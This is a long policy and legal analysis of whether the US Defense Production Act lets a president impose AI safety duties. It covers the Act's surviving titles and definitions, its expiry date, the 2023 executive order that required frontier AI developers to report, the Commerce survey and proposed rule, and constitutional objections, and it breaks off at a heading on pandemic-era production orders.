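# The Defense Production Act and emergency powers as a basis for AI safety obligations

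## What the Defense Production Act allows, and for how long

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the government help pay for new factories, demand information from businesses, and require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. For most of the law's history, the government applied it to companies that made goods such as missiles and medical supplies. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their largest models, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against one of those developers. The law is now part of a debate over whether a president can make AI companies do safety work under existing law or needs a new act of Congress.

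"Safety work" is a loose phrase. It covers at least five demands, and a law that supports one of them may give no support to the next:

- Reporting: the company tells the government something, for instance that it is training a very large model, or what its own tests found.
- Testing: the company runs tests it might otherwise have skipped, such as red-teaming (trying to make a model behave dangerously or break its safeguards), or lets government testers in to run them.
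- Changing a product: the company adds, removes or rewrites a safeguard. A government could order a safeguard off as well as on.
- Withholding a product: the company delays a release, takes a model offline, or keeps it from certain customers.
- Devoting research effort: the company commits staff, money or computing power to making AI safe, whether or not any particular product needs it.

Reading a research requirement into a statute about wartime supply takes a much broader interpretation than reading in a reporting requirement, because the company must use its scarcest resources on a task officials have chosen. A company that only has to report can otherwise do as it likes.

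### The three surviving titles

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The original law had seven titles. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that when Congress first renewed the law in 1953, it dropped the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. Of these, the requisition power came closest to letting the government seize a company's assets. Titles I, III and VII remain.

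Title I covers priorities and allocations. Suppose a tire factory is fully booked with orders from car dealers, and the army places a rated order (a purchase order with a DPA priority rating) for truck tires. The factory must generally accept the army's order and fill it before the dealers' orders. The army still pays, and the tires are of a kind the factory already makes. Title I also allows allocation orders, which reserve, direct or cap the use of materials, services or facilities. Before using this broader power to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

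Under Title III, the government can promise to buy a company's products, lend it money, guarantee its bank loans, or subsidize it. A maker of surgical gloves, for example, might build a second production line only if it had guaranteed sales. Companies can decline these offers, so Title III is a poor tool against an unwilling company but might suit one that would do the work if someone else paid.

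Title VII holds the general provisions, including the definitions and the expiry date. Its section 705 lets the government demand information, reports and records. For example, the Commerce Department might typically send shipyards a questionnaire about how many welders they employ and where they buy their steel, and the shipyards would have to answer. The title also provides for voluntary agreements, which let competitors cooperate under government sponsorship with a defense against antitrust claims. It also lets the president block certain foreign purchases of American companies, a power that a separate body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, administers.

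Of the five demands, reporting fits well under section 705. The government could use Title III to pay for testing or research, but only with a willing partner. None of the three titles expressly authorizes the government to make a company test, alter or hold back its product because the product is dangerous. A government lawyer who wants one of those results has to base it on a purchase order, an allocation or a request for information.

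### What counts as national defense, and whether AI does

Almost every DPA power depends on a link to "national defense". Congress has widened that term several times, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) described in June 2025 testimony. The early wording centered on the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. By 1992 the definition covered programs for military and energy production or construction, military assistance to foreign nations, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations in 2009. The resulting definition, in section 702 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4552), is still in force.

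Presidents have used the act's broad definition of national defense for purposes ranging from expanding missile production to speeding deliveries of baby formula. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas transmission, processing and storage were essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). One bill before the current Congress would add housing to the definition, and another would add public health emergencies. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the law has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. A president who tied AI to national defense would be making a fairly modest claim by recent standards.

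The definition does not mention AI, so an AI obligation has to be tied to one of the listed programs. This is easy for a model that the armed forces use. It is also fairly easy for a model that could help attackers break into power grids or banks, since the list includes protecting critical infrastructure. Section 702 defines critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, economic security, or public health and safety. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would come under homeland security. It is hard to see which program would cover harms such as biased hiring software or a chatbot's bad influence on teenagers. The risk that a future system might escape human control is an intermediate case. An official could call it a homeland security problem, but would be relying on a forecast, whereas most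 uses of the Act have relied on a shortage or a war.

National defense is only half of the test. The DPA powers also act on particular objects, and section 702 defines those too.

"Materials" are raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, along with technical information or services ancillary to their use. AI chips plainly qualify, but it is less clear whether a trained model does. A model is certainly a product in the commercial sense, and a developer could hand over a copy of its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) much as it would any other software. But the rest of the list consists mostly of physical goods, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. Most customers also never receive the model but send it questions over the internet, which looks more like buying a service.

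"Services" may be the more useful term for applying the Act to AI. It includes any effort "needed for or incidental to" the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, or other national defense programs. Running a model for a government customer meets this definition, and red-teaming a model before the military deploys it very likely does too. General research into how to make AI systems honest or controllable fits less clearly, because a government lawyer would have to identify what the research is needed for or incidental to. Citing future AI systems in general, whoever builds them, would be a weak answer. Citing a particular model that the Air Force is buying next spring would be much stronger, but it would justify much less research.

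The Act defines "facilities" as buildings, structures and other improvements to real property, plus services relating to their use. Farms, places of worship and private homes are exempt. The definition clearly covers data centers, but not AI models themselves. Computing time in a data center arguably counts as a service relating to the building's use, which could matter for any order about computing power.

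"Critical technology" is the easiest of the terms to satisfy, since it includes any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense. A president could designate frontier AI at any time. The designation would impose no duty on anyone, but it would strengthen the claim that much of a developer's work is a service under the Act. Effort that goes into developing a "critical technology item" counts as a service, and such an item is a material that employs, derives from or makes use of a critical technology. This reasoning assumes that a model counts as a material.

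These definitions are so broad that few serious uses of the DPA on a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) would fall outside them. But they settle only whether a power can apply to AI at all. If computing time is a service, the government may be able to require a developer to fill its orders first. It doesn't follow that the government may tell the developer how to use the computing time it keeps for itself.

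### Who uses the powers, and why an order needs a statute

The DPA gives its powers to the president, who delegates most of them. The main delegation is Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012. It divides the Title I powers among cabinet secretaries by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, Defense for water, and Commerce for everything else. The order has no category for AI, so chips, software and cloud computing all fall to Commerce.

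However, before Commerce can act, the same order requires the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security to determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. Defense does this for military programs, Energy for energy programs, and Homeland Security for most others. Using Title I to protect the electricity grid from AI-assisted hackers would therefore probably require two departments to agree.

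The order delegates powers under the other titles to more agencies. Agencies that buy for national defense may use the loan powers in Title III, and the Secretary of Defense manages the fund that pays for the title's incentives. Any agency exercising a delegated power may use section 705 to collect information for that purpose. A few decisions stay with the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president cannot delegate the finding normally required before the government makes purchases, purchase commitments or subsidies under section 303. In 2009 Congress tried to put someone in charge of coordinating the use of these powers by telling the president to appoint an executive director for an interagency DPA committee. No president did, and Congress later dropped the requirement.

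All of this depends on the difference between statutes, regulations and executive orders, which news coverage of AI policy often blurs. A statute, such as the DPA, is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs (or that Congress passes over a veto). A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority from a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. One example is the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the Commerce Department rulebook for most rated orders. An executive order, such as Order 13603, is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch.

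The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, so an executive order cannot normally create a new duty for a private company on its own. The president can order the Secretary of Commerce to ask every AI developer for its test results, but the developers have to answer only if a statute, such as section 705, requires it. The Constitution also gives the president some powers directly, and presidents have occasionally tried to use them to regulate industry, with poor results in court.

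The three forms also differ in how long they last. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, which is how the 2023 reporting duty for AI developers ended. An agency usually needs months of procedure to undo a regulation. Only Congress can repeal a statute, but a statute can also lapse if Congress gave it an expiry date, as it did with the DPA.

### The expiry date

The DPA has had a sunset clause from the start. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, by the Congressional Research Service's count, sometimes for five or six years. The most recent long renewal, in the defense bill Congress passed in 2018, expired on September 30, 2025, and the powers it covered lapsed until November. It was at least the second lapse in four decades, after a longer one from October 1990 to August 1991.

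Since then Congress has moved the date three times, by a few months each time:

| Law | Passed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 | 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Public Law 119-37 | November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

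The November 2025 step appears in an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The latest step is section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, whose text the Congressional Record (2026) printed when the bill came before the House on September 1. In a single sentence, section 2004 changes the DPA's expiration date to December 11. Government funding runs out the same day, and a shutdown could follow.

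As of December 3, 2026, nothing had moved that date. A long extension is under way, though. Representative French Hill, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed changing "2026" to "2031" in the sunset clause. The House adopted the proposal by voice vote in a batch of amendments to the annual defense bill, as the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running list of floor action, records. The House then passed the whole bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. (A curiosity: when the House voted, the clause read September 30, 2026. It now reads December 11, 2026, so the same edit, applied word for word, would give the powers ten weeks more than its sponsor had in mind.)

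Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on December 3 toward a single package of stopgap funding, the defense bill and other year-end business. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that negotiators might release a text that weekend. If the package fails, Congress may pass only another stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described talk of one lasting until February or March. The last stopgap extended the DPA, and the next might too, but that is a guess, since Congress let the powers lapse only a year ago.

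A more ambitious renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), is also pending. It would extend the law to September 30, 2031 and narrow the president's power to issue rated orders, among other changes. It would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, whose job would be to analyze fields including AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, and H.R. 7688 will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first.

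If Congress does not pass a new law by December 11, most of the Act will expire. The government could not issue new rated orders or allocation orders under Title I, or make new loans and purchase commitments under Title III. It would also lose section 705, so any demand for information from an AI developer based on that section would have no legal basis until Congress acted. Contracts and commitments that agencies had already made under the Act would continue, because the sunset clause protects them. The armed forces would keep a separate power, under the Selective Service Act, to place compulsory orders for their own needs.

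Four sections never expire:

- 50 U.S.C. 4514 (section 104 of the Act) bars the use of the DPA to impose wage or price controls unless Congress approves them first, and restricts its use to make private parties help with chemical or biological weapons.
- 50 U.S.C. 4557 (section 707) protects companies from liability for complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A supplier that delivers late to a private customer because a rated order came first can invoke it.
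- 50 U.S.C. 4558 (section 708) provides for voluntary agreements.
- 50 U.S.C. 4565 (section 721) covers the review and blocking of foreign investments.

During a lapse, rival developers could still cooperate on AI safety under government sponsorship and keep their antitrust defense, but the government could not use the DPA to make any of them report, sell or take part. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the export-control laws would remain in force because they are separate statutes not covered by the DPA's sunset clause.

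## The 2023 order that made AI developers report, and its revocation

The federal government first applied the DPA to AI developers by using the act's power to collect information. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it told federal agencies how to use and supervise AI, but one short part, section 4.2, told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies building the largest models or owning the largest computing clusters to report to the government. Commerce sent its first questions in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the reporting requirement lasted just under a year.

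### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary 90 days to impose the reporting duty, with the aim under the DPA of ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The DPA is a law about supply, and the order seems to treat safety as a condition of supply, because a model that breaks down or that an enemy can tamper with is of little use to the army, however many copies exist.

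The main duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined such a model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers) and could be used in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse questions about nerve gas.

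These companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- Training: any current or planned work to train or produce such a model, and how the company protected that work from sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security surrounded them.
- Red-teaming: how the model performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests exposed.

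Until NIST issued its guidance, the order required companies to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

A separate clause covered computing clusters. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. This caught cloud providers that trained no models themselves. (The same section of the order also called for a rule on cloud companies' foreign customers, but that rule rested on IEEPA rather than the DPA.)

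The words "has conducted" limited the duty to tests a developer had already run. A developer that had tested whether its model could help make a pathogen had to report the results, but one that had not run such a test could truthfully say it had none to report. Section 4.2 also did not require a model to pass any test, so this duty did not stop a company from reporting an alarming result and releasing the model immediately afterward.

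Officials sometimes made the order sound like more than a reporting requirement. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the remark and noted that companies did not yet have to follow any common testing standard. They therefore had no legal bar to meet.

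It would have been less clear whether developers had to test their models once NIST finished its guidance. The order covered a model's results in "relevant" tests based on that guidance, which could suggest that every developer would run them. But the duty was still to provide information, and making testing itself compulsory would have required clearer wording and a legal basis. The order also gave developers a slight reason to test less, since those who tested more had more to disclose, but this probably had little effect in practice. Developers test for their own purposes, and few would have wanted to tell the Commerce Department that they hadn't tested.

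### A training run against the threshold

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training. The order therefore used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. It also applied to any computing cluster whose machines sat in one data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

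Suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. With 30 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under the line. If the developer adds another 10 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^26 and the company has to report. The two models might be almost equally capable.

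On a cluster that just meets the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, the larger run would take 1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days. A run of exactly 10^26 operations would take a little under 12 days. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the larger run would take about five weeks.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster would cross it in under 17 minutes. It is probably lower because a model trained on genetic sequences can be far smaller than a general chatbot and still be useful to someone designing a pathogen.

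Commerce wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so in its first year the duty mostly concerned models that companies were planning or still training, plus the clusters that could train them. Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds at all in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Such thresholds are crude, but a company can check them before it starts training, when it can't yet test how dangerous the finished model will be.

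### The power behind the duty

The order's binding force came from section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4555). It lets the president obtain information from any person, and require reports and record-keeping, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may also inspect books, premises and property and take sworn testimony. All of this must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information to study whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense.

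Congress attached two conditions. An official with the proper authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

The government usually uses section 705 to conduct industrial base surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce best known for export controls, runs them, often at the request of the armed forces or another agency. BIS counts more than 60 surveys and assessments since 1986. Its *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive'*, which began in 2012 with the Air Force, NASA and the agency that runs American spy satellites, traced who supplied whom in the space industry, because the government knew little about the smaller suppliers. BIS had also studied software before the 2023 order. Its *Industrial Base Assessments* page lists a 2020 study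 of software in infrastructure networks.

A typical questionnaire covers staff, finances, suppliers, production and research spending. Under the standing rules, reproduced on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* page, a company must reply in full by the deadline and cannot give totals where the bureau asked for specifics. It also cannot withhold answers because of a private confidentiality agreement with a customer. Extensions are generally limited to two weeks. The bureau may exempt some recipients, including businesses less than a year old. That exemption would leave a gap for AI, where a well-funded new laboratory can grow very quickly.

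If a company refuses, the bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who willfully fails to comply also faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a frontier training run, but contempt of court and prison for a named executive are more serious threats.

In return, the government has to keep the answers confidential. The bureau treats everything it receives in a survey this way and publishes only aggregates, and the responses are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Officials may disclose them only after a determination that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully leaks them faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

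The government can sometimes benefit from the power without using it. In 2021, during a computer chip shortage, Commerce sent chip makers and their customers a voluntary questionnaire. Secretary Gina Raimondo told Fortune (2021) that she had warned the industry she might invoke the DPA if companies didn't answer.

### The survey of January 2024 and the proposed rule

Raimondo made the AI survey mandatory. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent it to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo described the plan the same day at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following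 President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report.

Little is public about which companies answered. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024), published that October, stated that companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, training plans and large clusters. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeated this almost word for word. Neither document named a company, and a note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, describes the respondents only as major AI developers and compute providers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether everyone answered fully, or whether any official acted on what a company disclosed. Because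 the confidentiality rule kept these details private, the best evidence that the duty worked comes from the administration that imposed it.

The order called for information on an ongoing basis, but a single survey covers only one point in time. In September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed a rule adding a new section, 702.7, to its survey regulations. Companies would have reported every quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15.

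A developer that plans to begin a training run above 10^26 operations in August, for example, must include the run in its April 15 notice, because each notice covers the next six months. The bureau then sends detailed questions, which the developer has 30 days to answer. The developer has 14 days to fix any incomplete answers. If the bureau asks for clarification, the developer has seven days to respond, though it can ask for more time. After the run is over and the developer has nothing further to report, it must still confirm that for seven more quarters before it can stop reporting.

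The bureau also adjusted the thresholds:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations | left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | more than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
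| Cluster location | a single data center | no such condition |

In a less obvious change, the questions still had to cover the order's subjects but could also cover "other information" about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The bureau's summary of the order lists this item as if the president had required it, but the order doesn't include it.

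The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, a surprisingly wide range given that it had just run a compulsory survey. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is much more than the 8 to 14 hours per response that the bureau estimated for its whole survey program in a 2025 notice, but still only about two months of one employee's time.

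Commenters disagreed about the rule. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that companies report unforeseen behavior by their systems within a week of discovering it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule as an abuse of the DPA.

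### Whether section 705 reached this far

The bureau first based the rule on the text of section 705, which is very broad. It then argued at greater length from the defense industry's dependence on AI. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already built AI models into their products, the bureau wrote in the Federal Register, and general-purpose models could improve those products further. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident might kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also needed to know what dangerous capabilities developers had found, so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries with the same tools.

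The bureau tied these questions to decisions the DPA lets the government make, such as whether to stimulate the development of certain models or invest in parts of the industrial base. That link matters because an inquiry under section 705 has to help administer the Act, which includes deciding where to spend Title III money. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, had called the DPA one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, though it advised against using the Act's full authority at that time.

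Republican officials thought the link was a pretext. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that Congress meant the DPA to secure munitions in wartime, and that the AI companies had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Raimondo replied that AI, chips, satellites and drones were today's counterparts to tanks and missiles. The foundation added that the DPA exists to fix shortages and that AI was not in short supply. At another hearing, a member objected in an opening statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives that Congress had "wisely" not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

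Obernolte's argument about wartime is weak, because Congress has widened "national defense" well beyond war and section 705 doesn't require a war. The foundation's point about shortages is stronger as a reading of Title I or Title III, but much weaker against section 705, where Congress authorized studies of industrial capability without requiring a shortage first. Finding out whether a shortage is coming is one good reason to run a survey.

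Mehra (2025) makes the most careful version of the objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra concedes that section 705 gives the president "significant discretion" over reporting, but stresses that this discretion is for administering the Act, whose purpose is to keep critical goods and services available for defense. On this view, the 2023 order instead collected information for future AI regulation. Using a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court case about President Clinton's order on federal contractors, Mehra argues that a president must show a clear "nexus", or connection, between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra also suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before reading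 a statute to grant power of vast importance.

The nexus test is a sensible way to frame the dispute, although the court's remarks on nexus in *Reich* did not decide that case. The court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law. Mehra's application of the test is less convincing. The brief quotes passages on discrimination, job losses, ethical development and the labeling of AI content to show that the 2023 order pursued vague social aims, but those passages come from the order's opening sections on general policy. Section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, the availability of reliable AI for uses including national defense, and its questions about stolen weights, biological weapons and cyberattacks fit that purpose fairly well. Mehra also says section 4.2 imposed testing requirements, but it did not.

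Near the end of the brief, Mehra accepts that a president could use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if the aim were to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra's list of lawful mandates even includes requiring developers to "evaluate and train" their models so that they can counter an adversary's attacks. That would demand much more than anything in the Biden order, since companies would have to run tests and change products, and section 705 mentions neither. So even a leading critic of the order objected mainly to its purpose, and would have let a president with a different purpose demand more.

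The objection is stronger against the proposed rule than against the survey. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, contrasts the bureau's existing power to conduct surveys with the "ongoing periodic reporting" that the rule would have added. A study normally has a question and an end date. The proposed rule had no end date, and its open-ended category of "other information" is hard to reconcile with the condition that officials define the scope of an inquiry before it starts. These features make the rule start to look like a permanent regulator's reporting requirement.

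The government still has a decent answer in the statute's text, which lets the president require reports "by regulation" and require companies to keep records. Both powers suggest continuing duties. A court that took those words at face value would probably have upheld the January 2024 survey easily, and might well have upheld quarterly reports on training runs, clusters and security. The "other information" category was the part most likely to be struck down.

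None of this would extend section 705 from reporting to testing. "Obtain such information" is a poor way to describe ordering someone to carry out an experiment. The ordinary surveys already make companies create something new, since they have to compile figures and sometimes forecast, and a government lawyer could argue that running a test and writing up the result is more of the same. But a company can make a forecast in an afternoon with a spreadsheet, while a serious red-team test can take specialists weeks and needs computing power that the company would otherwise use elsewhere.

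### Compelled speech and demands for records

A company could also have argued that the reporting duty violated the Constitution, even if section 705 covered it. No court ruled on either question.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it, but courts give the government more room to require factual disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee unless they won to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. The government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they reasonably serve a legitimate interest and do not unduly burden the speaker. *Zauderer* concerned misleading advertisements, but the federal appeals court in Washington has since accepted interests other than preventing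 deception, as in a 2014 case about labels showing where meat comes from.

Those cases involve messages to customers. A confidential report to an agency is in one way easier to defend, because the company does not have to show the public the government's message. Businesses routinely file factual reports on taxes, pollution and workplace injuries, and courts seldom see a free speech problem. But courts can still strike down a confidential reporting requirement. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), brought by the same foundation that later opposed the AI rule, the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state their lists of major donors. The state had promised to keep the lists private, but the Court found that the demand burdened the donors' freedom of association and was not tailored closely enough to the state's needs.

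*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in August 2024, is closer to the situation of AI developers. California had required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. Although the reports would go to the state's attorney general rather than the public, the court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on contested questions about speech.

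Most of section 4.2 looks safe by comparison because it covers facts, such as a data center's location or the number of successful attacks in a red-team test. Reporting how a model might influence "real or virtual events" comes closer to the California problem, since it could involve a judgment about persuasion and politics, but the order's interim rule required only results the company already had. The proposed rule's extra category would have increased the risk. Answering a question such as "Which of your model's behaviors present concerns to national security?" requires an opinion, and a company could object to that with some chance of success.

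The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, gives companies less help. In the leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which also concerned compulsory reports, the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission demand that salt producers file detailed accounts showing that they were obeying an earlier order. An agency may require such information without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A request for the results of particular tests on models above a stated size easily meets this standard, provided section 705 authorizes the inquiry.

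Companies could have based a procedural objection on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand for their guest records before they are penalized for refusing. The bureau's subpoenas offer that chance because a judge has to enforce them. But the bureau's rules also allow prosecution for willfully ignoring the survey, and they do not mention a subpoena as a first step. A developer that refused on principle would want the government to seek enforcement of a subpoena in court before prosecuting. Section 705 also mentions inspecting laboratories in person, which would raise harder questions about warrants, but the 2023 order did not call for inspections.

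### What the revocation ended, and what it left

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded many other Biden-era orders. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's stated policy. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

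The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not finalized in a November 2024 copy, after the comment period had closed. The survey regulations that the bureau posts for respondents end at section 702.6, just before where the AI section would have gone. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the quarterly reporting duty it would have created needed no formal repeal.

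The revocation left section 705, the 2012 delegation order (Executive Order 13603) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's general survey rules in place. The survey program continued, and in 2025 the bureau sought to extend its approval to collect information from about 28,000 respondents, whose answers would still be mandatory. Its supporting statement, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, cites section 705 and the 2012 order as authority. The statute's confidentiality rule also continued to cover whatever AI developers had told the government in 2024.

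The Trump administration has sought a disclosure policy by other means. Its December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A June 2026 order relies on voluntary review of new models.

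A later president could bring back a compulsory survey almost at once. The delegation to Commerce and the rules for surveys are already in place, and the 2024 questionnaire could serve as a draft. The bureau ran its AI survey under a general approval for collecting information, so it might not need separate approval for a new one, provided the general approval is current. In 2023 and 2024 it took 88 days to get from the president's signature to the survey, and a second attempt could go faster. The thresholds would need revising because training runs have grown and some existing models now exceed 10^26 operations.

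Quarterly reporting would take longer to put in place. The bureau took more than ten months after the order to publish its draft, then allowed 30 days for comments, and had no final rule three months after that. A new administration could reuse the draft, but it would have to invite comments again or explain why the old ones sufficed. Companies that answered without protest in 2024 might also sue over a permanent duty to report.

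All this assumes that the DPA is in force, but the power to demand information may outlast most of the Act. Section 705 grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If most of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026, the government could argue that it may keep demanding information until late 2028. A company could reply that the sunset clause does not list section 705 among the parts that survive, so the two extra years would lapse along with the section that grants them. The government would answer that this reading gives the phrase no effect. Its position would be stronger if it were finishing an inquiry that began before the lapse than if it were sending AI developers a new survey, because the extra years look like time to finish existing work.

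## How the government compels production: the pandemic orders

The government can use Section 705 to make a company answer questions, but it needs Title I to make a company produce something. Most uses of Title I are routine. *Defense Production Act* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted more than 2.5 million priority ratings that selected agencies placed on orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. The Pentagon uses these ratings when it orders aircraft and ships, mostly from companies that want the business.

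Between 2020 and 2022, two presidents turned the same power on ventilators, vaccines, meat and baby formula.

### The General Motors ventilators

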